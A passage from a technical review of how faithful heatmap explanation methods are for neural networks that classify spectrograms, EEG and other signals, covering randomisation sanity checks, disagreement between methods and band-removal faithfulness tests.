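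Neither cause is specific to photographs. On a spectrogram, multiplication by the input would copy loud bands into the heatmap, and the edge effect would mark the moments when sounds begin. Both would look like plausible evidence. An engineer investigating a knocking fault, for example, expects the heatmap to highlight the start of each knock. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Buck and colleagues offer limited support for it, as they expect regions of a spectrogram with stronger activations to dominate integrated gradients maps if the gradients there also point the right way, but they did not randomise their network.

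The copying should also depend on the scale. In decibels, the same two bands are at −20 and −40 dB. With a silent baseline at −100 dB, their distances from the baseline are 80 and 60 dB, and the louder band gets the larger absolute score in only 59% of random networks. Using decibels should therefore make loud bands less dominant. With an all-zero baseline, the distances are 20 and 40 dB, and the quieter band gets the larger absolute score in 70% of random networks.

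### A test on a spectrogram classifier

Direct tests on spectrogram classifiers are rare. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) trained a network with 12 convolutional layers to recognise 50 kinds of environmental sound, then ran the weight test on it. Grad-CAM's heatmaps hardly changed as they randomised more of the network's layers.

This result may differ from the one on photographs because Paissan and colleagues measured structural similarity, by which Grad-CAM had looked insensitive on photographs too. But the measure may not explain all of the difference, because the maps they show for one recording also look much the same before and after randomization. Either way, researchers who use Grad-CAM on spectrograms shouldn't rely on its having passed the test on photographs in 2018.

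Paissan and colleagues ran the test mainly to support their own method, L-MAC, whose maps did change. This is weak evidence for L-MAC, which trains a second network to turn the classifier's internal values into a mask over the spectrogram. Randomizing the classifier gives the second network values unlike those it was trained on, so its mask would probably change even if the original mask had been unfaithful.

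### Simulated EEG with known answers

Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, ran both randomisation tests and also checked the heatmaps against the true location of the signal. They simulated one-second EEG recordings with 62 channels, so they knew where the signal was. The network took the raw voltages as a grid of time steps by channels, not a spectrogram.

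They set the network three tasks:

- **Time:** recognise four kinds of brief voltage peak or dip, which differed in timing, direction or position in the brain.
- **Frequency:** recognise which of four frequency bands contained a burst of activity.
- **Position:** decide whether a signal came from the left or right half of the brain.

They repeated each task at five noise levels. At the lowest level, the networks were at least 98% accurate on every task. At the highest, accuracy fell to 74% for time and 42% for frequency, where guessing would give 25%, and to 72% for position, where guessing would give 50%.

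For the first two tasks, Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured what share of each heatmap's total score lay on the true signal. For position, every electrode picks up some of the signal, so they measured the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the true pattern across the scalp. They then randomised the weights or the labels and measured how similar the heatmaps remained to the originals.

Among the twelve methods, the more accurate ones were not always more sensitive to what the network had learned. The gradient map located the signal well in time, yet it hardly changed when the weights or labels were random. Grad-CAM did change, but it was among the least accurate methods at locating a signal in time because its feature maps are too coarse. It was one of the two most accurate methods for position, although its accuracy fell quickly at the highest noise level. Score-CAM, a related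 method that masks the input instead of using gradients, was equally accurate for position but hardly changed under randomisation.

DeepLIFT did best overall. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input and traces the differences back to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient map multiplied by the input did almost as well. Integrated gradients was not among the twelve methods.

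The gradient map's failure is surprising, since it had passed on photographs. Discarding the signs of the scores may be part of the reason. Captum, one of the two libraries that Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used, takes the absolute value of gradient maps by default, whereas the three best methods keep the signs. Taking absolute values can by itself make maps more alike, as it does for the two-band network. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also has no negative scores and it passed.

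The truth check is also limited because it compares the heatmap with the signal that the researchers added, and the network may have used only part of that signal. In the frequency task, the network had to tell frequencies apart, but the heatmap had no frequency axis. It therefore couldn't show which frequencies mattered, and a good score on that task means only that the heatmap located the burst in time.

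Results from one network may also not carry over to others. The simulated-EEG study used a plain network with six convolutional layers. Širca and colleagues cite it in support of using layer-wise relevance propagation on large pretrained EEG networks. On two of their networks the method gave no interpretable maps, so they switched to the gradient map multiplied by the input.

### Pen movements and a single spike

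Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, tested twelve methods, including gradient maps and integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, on one-dimensional signals. They report detailed randomisation results for one dataset, which contains recordings of pen movements from people writing 20 characters. They describe the results on their other datasets as similar. They computed heatmaps for 100 test recordings.

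When the network was trained on random labels, its heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.05 to 0.2 with the original ones. The correlations for integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and two related methods were about three times as high as for the gradient map. This fits the idea that multiplying by the input preserves some of the input's structure, but Guided Backprop does not multiply by the input, so there must be other causes as well.

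In the weight test, Guided Backprop's result depended on the order in which the layers were randomised. When Mercier and colleagues worked backwards from the last layer, Guided Backprop's heatmaps stayed close to the originals, while the correlation for the other methods fell by 0.5 or more. When they started from the first layer, randomising that layer alone made every method's heatmaps unrelated to the originals.

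The pictures were less reassuring than the correlations. In one example, a single spike in one of three channels made a recording abnormal, and integrated gradients still marked the spike for a network trained on random labels. The heatmap was probably just copying the input, since the spike was the point furthest from the zero baseline. But the network may also have used the spike to memorise the random labels, in which case the heatmap was right.

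Across these studies, the same method often gets different results. The table shows whether heatmaps changed when the weights were random:

| Method | Photographs | Environmental sounds | Simulated EEG | Pen movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Yes | – | Hardly | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Mainly the signs | – | – | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, but hardly by structural similarity | Hardly | Yes | – |
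| Guided Backprop | No | – | Hardly | Mainly if lower layers were random |

Another contradictory result comes from brain scans, where *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) found that Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM, the gradient map and integrated gradients all did consistently well in both tests. No method except perhaps the signed version of integrated gradients has a consistent record, and even that one has had few tests on signals.

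### Ten untrained music networks

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, ran a different kind of weight test on networks that take mel-spectrograms. Their method, audioLIME, uses no gradients. It splits a recording into instruments, switches them on and off in different combinations, and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. Each instrument's weight in that sum shows how much it contributed to the prediction.

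In the first experiment, networks were trained to tell guitar from piano using music in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. Accuracy was above 99% on test music with the same pattern, but fell to 13% when the drums accompanied the piano instead, or 5% if the music also included strings. The networks had evidently learned to detect drums. When a network predicted "guitar" for music with the drums swapped, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important instrument more than 99% of the time.

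Haunschmid and colleagues then applied audioLIME to ten untrained networks, using a two-second excerpt from every test song. They point out that a single explanation would reveal little, because the method always returns weights, and these may look reasonable by chance. So they counted how often each instrument ranked first. The drums no longer dominated, and the top instrument looked random. They judged this from a chart rather than a statistical test, but the contrast with the trained networks is large.

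This design would work for heatmaps too. A researcher could record which frequency band scores highest in each of several hundred spectrograms, for the trained network and for each of ten untrained ones. For example, Buck and colleagues' heatmaps of machine sounds were brightest at the loudest frequencies. If untrained networks' heatmaps were also brightest there, the pattern would be poor evidence of what the trained network had learned.

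### What the critics object to

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that sanity-check results depend too much on the task. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their similar heatmaps may both be correct.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, they added shapes to the pictures of digits. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both maps differed from a random network's. They got similar results with pairs of small photographs in which only one determined the label. So Guided Backprop's maps do depend on the network, at least in some tasks.

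A spectrogram of one bird call in silence has the same problem as a handwritten digit. A more informative test would mix bird calls with engine noise and train one network to identify the bird and another to identify the engine. A heatmap method that produces the same map for both networks on the same recording would clearly have failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They prove that scoring by structural similarity favours noisy heatmaps, so a method that returned unrelated random speckles for every network would score almost perfectly. Gradient maps are often speckled, which may help explain why they do well. The similarity between heatmaps from two properly trained networks would be a useful baseline. If a random network's heatmap is no less similar to the original than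 another trained network's, the test gives very little evidence that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned.

Binder and colleagues also show that heatmaps should stay somewhat similar when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to part of the input, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that part dark both before and after randomization. They also prove that parts of a feature map with much larger values will probably still contribute most after random weights replace the layers above, for much the same reason that the louder band usually dominates in the two-band network.

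Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap ought to stay similar too, because the output has partly stayed the same. Anyone who runs the test should therefore report how much the class scores changed as well as how much the heatmaps did.

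Starting the randomisation at the first layer avoids some of these problems, since it destroys the strong activations that would otherwise persist. But every method in the pen-movement study passed this version of the test, so it may be too easy. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

The test result also depends on the architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that heatmaps changed by different amounts in different networks, and that Guided Backprop combined with SmoothGrad failed on one of them. A pass therefore applies only to the method, network and dataset tested, and researchers need to repeat the test on their own networks and data.

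Despite these objections, a heatmap must depend on the network it is meant to explain, but this dependence does not guarantee that the heatmap is faithful. Random speckles meet the requirement, and so did Grad-CAM on simulated EEG, although it located signals poorly in time.

### Maps that hide a changed calculation

Heatmaps from newer methods and networks can also resemble the originals after the network's weights are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised all the layers of three photograph classifiers. For a vision transformer, which processes a photograph as a set of patches, the heatmaps from one form of layer-wise relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with those made before randomisation. For VGG-16, the heatmaps from another form had a correlation of 0.341.

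The study also measured how much randomisation changed the calculation behind the heatmaps, which spreads the score over many routes through the network. It compared how the score was distributed over the routes before and after randomisation, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no routes in common. As the layers were randomised, the distance rose to about the level expected for a completely random network. Much of this change disappeared when the routes were summed into one number per pixel.

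This explains how a method can use the network's weights at every step and still produce a map that hardly depends on them. It doesn't help someone who sees only the map, but it suggests that future tests could compare the calculations as well as the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* did not try this on signals.

Shuffled labels are already used as a control for other kinds of explanation. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026), a study of networks that classify EEG recordings, measures how the predicted probability falls when parts of the input change. It also retrained all nine of its networks on shuffled labels with the same settings, and they classified recordings from new people correctly only 26.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers who use this control for heatmaps should also report how well the retrained network fits its shuffled training data. If it has not memorised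 them, its class scores may hardly vary between recordings, and a changed heatmap would then be weak evidence that the original one reflected real learning.

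## How far do the methods disagree about the same signal?

Different methods can give different heatmaps for the same network and recording. Suppose the two-band network has no ceiling, its class score is 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂, and a recording has strength 10 in the low band and 1 in the high band. The gradient map is (0.2, 0.7), which ranks the high band first. Occlusion and integrated gradients from silence both give (2, 0.7), which ranks the low band first.

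None of these maps is wrong, because they measure different things. The gradient map shows how much the score would rise if a band gained one unit of energy, while the other two show how much of the score each band contributes. Methods disagree when their heatmaps differ for the same network and input. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) separates this from variation between training runs, which it studies by applying a single method to several retrained copies of a speech classifier.

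### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had come across conflicting explanations. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods can't be compared, because one method's scores may be slopes and another's shares of a probability. Most instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

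Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four count how many of the top features two explanations share, requiring them to match in rank, sign, both or neither. The other two compare the order of a longer list of features, one by Spearman correlation and one by the share of pairs in the same order. The choice of measure can change how much two heatmaps appear to agree. If the top two bands score 0.5 and −0.3 in one heatmap and 0.4 and 0.3 in another, agreement is 100% on features and ranks but 50% when signs must also match.

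On 1,449 photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no rank correlation across all pixels (0.001), while LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide random combinations of image segments and fit a weighted sum to the network's outputs. KernelSHAP weights the samples so that the results estimate Shapley values. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on whether the scores refer to pixels or to larger segments. This is plausible, but LIME and KernelSHAP may also agree because they work in similar ways, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

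A correlation over all pixels can also exaggerate disagreement. Most pixels of a spectrogram may be background with scores near zero. The ranking of these scores is largely accidental, yet each background pixel counts as much as a pixel in the decisive sound. If one map marks a click one pixel later than another, the two marks may not overlap at all, although an engineer would read both maps the same way.

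### Evidence from birdsong and brain signals

In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) recorded the songs of Bewick's wren, a small songbird, and trained a network on spectrograms to distinguish two regional types, Eastern and Mexican. The network classified 94.8% of test clips correctly. The researchers then picked one test clip of each type at random and compared the heatmaps from four methods by eye, without an agreement score.

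LIME highlighted different regions on each run on the same picture, and sometimes marked empty ones. The researchers wanted a stable overall explanation from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, so they made a single map and laid it over every picture. Comparing that map with the others therefore doesn't show how much the methods disagree about a single clip.

Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT both highlighted the trill near the end of the songs. In Mexican songs, Grad-CAM often marked the reverberation after the song as well, while DeepLIFT marked only the song itself. Faruqui and colleagues treat this as a fault in Grad-CAM, which could have two causes. The network's last convolutional layer leads into fully connected layers, so averaging the gradients can highlight places that don't affect the class score. Each cell in that layer also depends on about a third of a second of sound, so a cell just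 after the song can respond to the end of the trill. But the network may in fact use the reverberation, for example if the two kinds of bird sang in different surroundings. Silencing the reverberation and measuring the change in the class score would help show whether it does.

Two further studies use raw EEG voltages over time rather than images. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used recordings from 140 people, half of them with depression. The networks classified 91% of people correctly, and five explanation methods ranked the 19 EEG channels by importance. The study compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of channel pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

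Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had a tau of 0.93, so they ordered only about 6 of the 171 pairs of channels differently. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values using DeepLIFT's rules, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, so it ordered about 48 to 55 pairs differently. The baselines may explain part of this gap, since DeepSHAP used 40 random training samples and integrated gradients used zeros or noise.

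The high agreement is only limited evidence that the methods highlight the same parts of the signal. The network mixes all channels in its first layers, so Grad-CAM can locate a moment but not a channel. To get channel scores, the researchers supplemented it with the gradient multiplied by the input, a method closely related to integrated gradients. The rankings also average absolute scores over time, recordings and people, so two methods could highlight different moments in every recording and still rank the channels identically. When the researchers looked at moments in time, they found no consistent patterns across people or training runs.

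Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, applied six methods to five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many EEG recordings and then adapted to a task. For each method, they report a consistency score based on its rank correlations with the other methods. Some of the results are:

| Network | Recordings | Consistency of the five other methods | Consistency of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
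| CBraMod | Healthy people | 0.70 to 0.71 | −0.36 |
| CBraMod | People with depression | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.73 |
| EEGMamba | Healthy people | 0.29 to 0.58 | −0.27 |
| EEGMamba | People with depression | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.22 |
| CBraMod | Abnormal EEG | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| LaBraM | Abnormal EEG | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.25 |

The same six methods can evidently agree well on one network and badly on another. In CBraMod's results for healthy people, Grad-CAM is the outlier. If each method's score is its average agreement with all the others, the other five agree with each other at about 0.97, and Grad-CAM alone lowers their scores to 0.70. Ma and Wang explain that Grad-CAM relies on feature maps that keep the input's layout, and these networks don't have such maps. The depression results use 100 correctly classified samples per group, but the abnormal EEG results list only one person per class, so the contrast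 between CBraMod and LaBraM could be specific to those people.

Ma and Wang also used each method to rank time segments in recordings of epileptic discharges, and compared the rankings with the effect of masking the segments one by one. On EEGMamba, SHAP's ranking was identical to the masking ranking, so the other methods' correlations with masking are also their correlations with SHAP: 0.8 for GradientSHAP (a variant of integrated gradients), 0.6 for integrated gradients, −0.3 for LIME and −0.4 for occlusion. On CBraMod, four methods each had a correlation of 0.8 with masking. Ma and Wang consider this moderate evidence that those methods are reliable.

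That evidence is weak because a correlation of 0.8 means little when both networks divide a recording into only five segments. Equal scores also don't show that the four rankings were the same, since two rankings that each correlate at 0.8 with masking can correlate at only 0.3 with each other.

### Why the maps differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a weighted sum to the network around the input. They differ mainly in which inputs they use for the fit:

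- The gradient map uses only tiny changes to the input.
- SmoothGrad uses copies with random noise.
- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses copies faded towards zero.
- Occlusion covers one part at a time.
- LIME and KernelSHAP cover many parts in random combinations.

Han and colleagues also proved that no method can be best for all of these. Every weighted sum has a worst-case error when used to describe the whole network, and the smallest of these errors measures how far the network is from being a weighted sum. If a heatmap fits well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the best heatmap without saying which changes to the signal matter.

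The theory fits what Krishna and colleagues found in data on criminal defendants. The gradient map agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs agreed less. The theory doesn't cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, so it can't explain why they differed on birdsong.

Differences in resolution also cause disagreement. On Buck and colleagues' machine sounds, integrated gradients marked fine details and occlusion marked broad regions, while Grad-CAM gave low scores to most of the spectrogram and missed rapidly changing patterns. A fair comparison would first average the finer maps over the cells of the coarsest one. If the maps then agree, the originals differed only in fine detail.

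Two methods can give the same band opposite signs without contradicting each other. In the network at the start, the gradient for the high band is 0.7, so more energy in that band would raise the score. If the baseline is a recording whose high band has an energy of 2, integrated gradients gives the band −0.7, because the band has one unit less energy than in the baseline, which lowers the score relative to the baseline's.

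### How the display can create or hide disagreement

Software usually rescales a heatmap before colouring it. Faruqui and colleagues removed all negative scores and then applied min–max scaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

H′ = (H − min H) / (max H − min H)

Here is one invented heatmap of four bands, displayed in different ways:

| Display | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
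|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Negatives removed, then scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Absolute values, then scaled | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Scaled with signs | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Band 2, which has a negative score, is the strongest evidence in the map. It is the brightest band if the software takes absolute values and disappears if the software removes negative scores. If the software keeps the signs when it scales the scores, band 4 looks fairly bright even though its score is zero. A reader who saw these three pictures labelled as three different methods would conclude that the methods disagree, although all three pictures show the same scores.

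Scaling can also hide differences. The scores (0.50, 0.51, 0.52) and (0, 0.5, 1) both become (0, 0.5, 1), so a nearly flat map looks the same as one with a clear peak. Taking absolute values makes two maps with exactly opposite signs identical. Adding up the scores along the frequency axis can make two maps look alike even if they mark different frequencies at the same moments. Lim and colleagues displayed some heatmaps of heart sounds this way, showing importance over time alone.

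When scores are scaled to between 0 and 1, a single extreme pixel can push all the others close to 0. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024), the average scaled score was only 0.002 to 0.017, depending on the method. With an ordinary colour scale, nearly the whole spectrogram would look unimportant. Capping the highest 1% of scores would reveal more of the map but would also make moderate scores look decisive.

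Min–max scaling and the choice of colours do not affect rank correlations, because neither changes the order of the scores. Rank correlations do change if the software removes signs or negative scores. Researchers should therefore compute agreement from the original scores and show all maps with the same treatment of signs, the same cap and a labelled colour scale.

### Complementary views or a free choice?

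Faruqui and colleagues regard the differing birdsong maps as complementary and combine Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT by taking either the average or the higher of the two scores at each pixel. As evidence for taking the higher score, they report that more pixels in the combined map exceed any given importance threshold. But this would be true of any two maps, even if one were random speckles, because the higher of two scores can't be below either of them.

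Mancini and colleagues tested more directly whether differing heatmaps complement each other, using a network that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. The network takes waveforms, so they added a step that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform, which let them draw heatmaps over spectrograms. They combined pairs of maps by keeping either the regions that both marked or the regions that at least one marked. If the maps are complementary, the second option should help most when they overlap little. They found no such trend, although the second option was better on average by some measures of faithfulness.

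Keeping only the shared regions worked best when the maps already overlapped a lot. This suggests that maps that agree tend to be more faithful, but the method's design may partly explain the result, because two maps with little overlap leave almost nothing to keep.

Maps can complement each other when they measure different things, as in the network with the score 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂. A researcher who defends disagreeing maps this way has to say what each one measures. This defence doesn't cover the reverberation in the birdsong, where the dispute is about whether the network uses a particular sound.

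The less charitable interpretation is that disagreement lets people pick the map they like. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, some of whom they had also interviewed, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two proposed a measure such as faithfulness.

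Choosing by intuition defeats one of the main purposes of a heatmap. In the worn bearings example, it would lead an engineer to prefer a map of the whine to a map of the hum and miss the flaw in the data. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found that a malicious user could include or leave out chosen features by selecting among explanations. The paper studied descriptions of how an input would have to change to alter the decision, not heatmaps, but someone with several conflicting heatmaps has a similar choice.

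A researcher can end up with a misleadingly convincing heatmap without acting in bad faith. Suppose they try ten combinations of method, baseline and display, and each has a one-in-ten chance of highlighting the expected region by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance that at least one map looks right is about 65%. The settings within each method add more options. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that changing a method's settings reversed the sign of some pixels' scores on photographs.

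Both interpretations can be true of the same set of maps, and they differ mostly in when the researcher makes the analysis choices. Researchers who fix the question, method, baseline and display before seeing any heatmaps can use several maps as different views, but those who choose afterwards should show all the maps they computed. Choosing by a measure of faithfulness is better than choosing by eye, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that users then have to choose among many measures.

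### Is agreement evidence?

Most methods can agree and still be misleading. In the two-band network with a ceiling, the gradient map, Grad-CAM and occlusion all give (0, 0) for the recording (1, 1) because the score is saturated, while integrated gradients from silence gives each band half the credit. A reader who followed the majority would conclude that neither band matters, although silencing both would remove the whole score.

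The methods can also agree because of the signal itself. In the Eastern birdsong, the parts that Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT both highlighted tended to be loud. DeepLIFT's scores grow with the input's difference from the baseline, and Grad-CAM's grow with the activity in the feature maps, so both may favour loud sounds whatever the network has learned. A randomisation test would show how much of the agreement arises this way.

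*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree by adjusting a setting during training. This may produce a network that is easier to describe, but high agreement is not an independent check on the heatmaps if the network was trained to produce it.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. In the depression study, integrated gradients had a tau of 0.89 with permutation importance, which swaps one channel's signal between recordings and measures how much the predicted probability changes. Integrated gradients agreed slightly more with Grad-CAM, at 0.93, but its agreement with permutation importance is better evidence that the networks rely on the highly ranked channels, because permutation importance uses no gradients and directly tests the effect of disrupting a channel.

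## Which heatmaps match what the network uses?

Changing the recording and measuring the network's output can show which heatmap is faithful, whereas checking whether different methods agree can't. If filtering out the worn bearing's whine barely changes the class score, but filtering out the room's hum changes it a lot, a heatmap that marks the whine is probably wrong about what the network uses. Most faithfulness tests on signals repeat this experiment systematically.

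### Removing a sound and measuring the effect

*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026), which explains the answers of language models that accept sound, gives a recipe for removing a frequency band. A Fourier transform turns the waveform into a spectrogram that keeps the phase. Software sets every value in the band to zero and reverses the transform, and the model processes the new waveform. If p is the probability of a word in the model's answer and p_b is its probability without band b, the importance of the band is

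g(b) = max(0, p − p_b)

Testing five bands takes five extra runs of the model, whereas testing five bands in each of 50 time slices would take 250. Going back to the waveform lets people listen to what the model received. Editing the spectrogram directly is simpler, but the edited picture may not correspond to any recording, because neighbouring frames overlap and share samples.

Researchers check a heatmap by averaging its scores within each band, then comparing how the bands rank by average score with how they rank by measured effect.

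Insertion and deletion curves test a finer ordering. For deletion, software removes the highest-scoring pixels first, then the next highest, and records the output after each step. A faithful heatmap should make the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so the area should be large. Suppose that the class score is 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ and that all three bands have an energy of 1:

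| Order in the heatmap | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (correct) | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.67 |
| 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.33 |

Some studies subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.33 for the correct order and −0.33 for the reversed one.

### Fourteen machines and five frequency bands

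The most detailed band test on spectrograms is by Buck and colleagues, who ran it on their detector of faulty machines. They had 200 test recordings for each of the 14 machine types. They set five bands of 1,600 Hz to zero, one at a time, and measured the absolute change in the anomaly score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this change and the average heatmap score in the band:

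| Machine | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandsaw | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.090 |
| Bearing | 0.889 | −0.054 | 0.424 | 0.311 |
| Fan | 0.976 | 0.239 | 0.389 | 0.292 |
| Gearbox | 0.595 | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.332 |
| Grinder | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.949 | 0.383 |
| Shaker | 0.974 | 0.579 | 0.449 | 0.371 |
| Slider | 0.943 | 0.781 | 0.474 | 0.502 |
| Toy car | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.480 | 0.225 |
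| Toy drone | 0.529 | 0.788 | 0.381 | 0.341 |
| Toy N-scale train | 0.639 | −0.154 | 0.595 | 0.680 |
| Toy tank | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.592 | 0.249 |
| Toy train | 0.961 | −0.253 | 0.380 | 0.509 |
| Vacuum | 0.968 | 0.605 | 0.367 | 0.320 |
| Valve | 0.726 | 0.209 | 0.353 | 0.751 |
| **Overall** | **0.884** | **0.536** | **0.530** | **0.400** |

Occlusion came first for nine of the 14 machines. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did equally well overall, but Grad-CAM was much less consistent. Integrated gradients did moderately well on almost every machine, while Grad-CAM's scores ranged from −0.253 to 0.922. An engineer who had checked Grad-CAM on the toy car would have been badly misled about how well it worked on the toy train.

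Their near tie also depends on how Buck and colleagues averaged. Before averaging, they converted each correlation ρ to

z = ½ · ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

and they converted the average back afterwards. This gives extra weight to very high correlations, of which Grad-CAM has several. The plain averages of the columns are 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.44 for Grad-CAM.

Occlusion has a built-in advantage in this test, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, because the test removes whole bands in nearly the same way that occlusion removes small patches. The 0.884 therefore shows mainly that the effects of small removals predict the effect of a large one. This is useful, because the prediction could have failed if the network had many interchangeable cues, but it is not an independent check of occlusion.

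The test may also favour integrated gradients over SmoothGrad. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that for a network that computes a weighted sum, the best method depends on how the test alters the input. Occlusion and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score if the test sets features to zero, while the gradient map and SmoothGrad do if it adds random noise to them. Silencing a band and slightly changing its energy can rank the bands differently, which is also why occlusion and the gradient map disagreed about the network with the score 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂. Buck and colleagues' network doesn't compute a weighted sum, so the proof doesn't cover it, but they used zeros both for the test and as the baseline of integrated gradients.

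With only five bands, a single recording would also need a perfect match to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided). Averaging over 200 recordings reduces this problem. But if the lowest band matters most in nearly every recording of a fan, a fixed map that always ranks that band first will still do well, even though it ignores the recording. A map of each band's loudness would be a good control.

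The statistics also need some caution, because Buck and colleagues don't make clear whether each correlation compares the five bands of one recording or compares recordings with each other. The p-values also don't track the correlations. A correlation of 0.090 for SmoothGrad on the bandsaw has a p-value of 0.000, while a correlation of 0.595 for integrated gradients on the N-scale train has a p-value of 0.861. The large gap between occlusion and the other methods is probably real for this test, but small differences are not worth interpreting.

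### Environmental sounds, with and without noise

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, used insertion and deletion on 400 recordings from ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of environmental sound. They repeated the test after adding white noise as strong as the recording itself. They also measured how often the network still chose the same class when it received only the highlighted part of the input. In each cell below, the first number is for clean recordings and the second for noisy ones:

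| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Same class from highlighted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 / 0.045 | 0.267 / 0.312 | 0.220 / 0.267 | 22.0% / 22.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.067 / 0.067 | 0.251 / 0.251 | 0.184 / 0.184 | 17.7% / 17.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 / 0.201 | 0.274 / 0.274 | 0.073 / 0.073 | 51.7% / 54.2% |
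| Gradient map | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.220 / 0.221 | 0.066 / 0.065 | 25.3% / 24.5% |

(For integrated gradients, the paper prints 0.264 and 0.310 in the fourth column, which does not match its own insertion and deletion scores. The order of the methods is the same either way.)

Integrated gradients is the best of the four by one measure and Grad-CAM by the other. The same split appeared on a second dataset, of city sounds. There, the network kept its answer for 80% of recordings when given the part Grad-CAM highlighted, and for none when given the parts the other three methods highlighted. Grad-CAM may do better on this measure because it marks broad patches, which preserve whole sounds, while the other methods leave scattered pixels. But a map that gave every pixel the highest score would keep the entire recording and so preserve every answer. Grad-CAM's 51.7% is therefore hard to judge without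 knowing how much of each spectrogram it kept.

The noise changed the averages very little. The heatmaps may still have been unstable, because the test scores each noisy recording's heatmap on that same noisy recording, and two completely different heatmaps could get the same score.

Kasmi and colleagues proposed a method that computes gradients for wavelet components instead of pixels. Its better version scored 0.197 for insertion minus deletion on the clean recordings, which is between the scores of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The class stayed the same in 71.8% of cases.

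### A Grad-CAM map of a leaking pipe

Ahmad, Ullah and Kim (2026), in *An Explainable Transfer Learning Framework Based on Acoustic Spectral Portraits*, checked their Grad-CAM maps in three ways, more than most applied studies do. Software converts one-second recordings of high-frequency vibrations in a pipe's wall into images of 80 time steps by 512 frequencies, and their network uses these images to decide whether the pipe is leaking.

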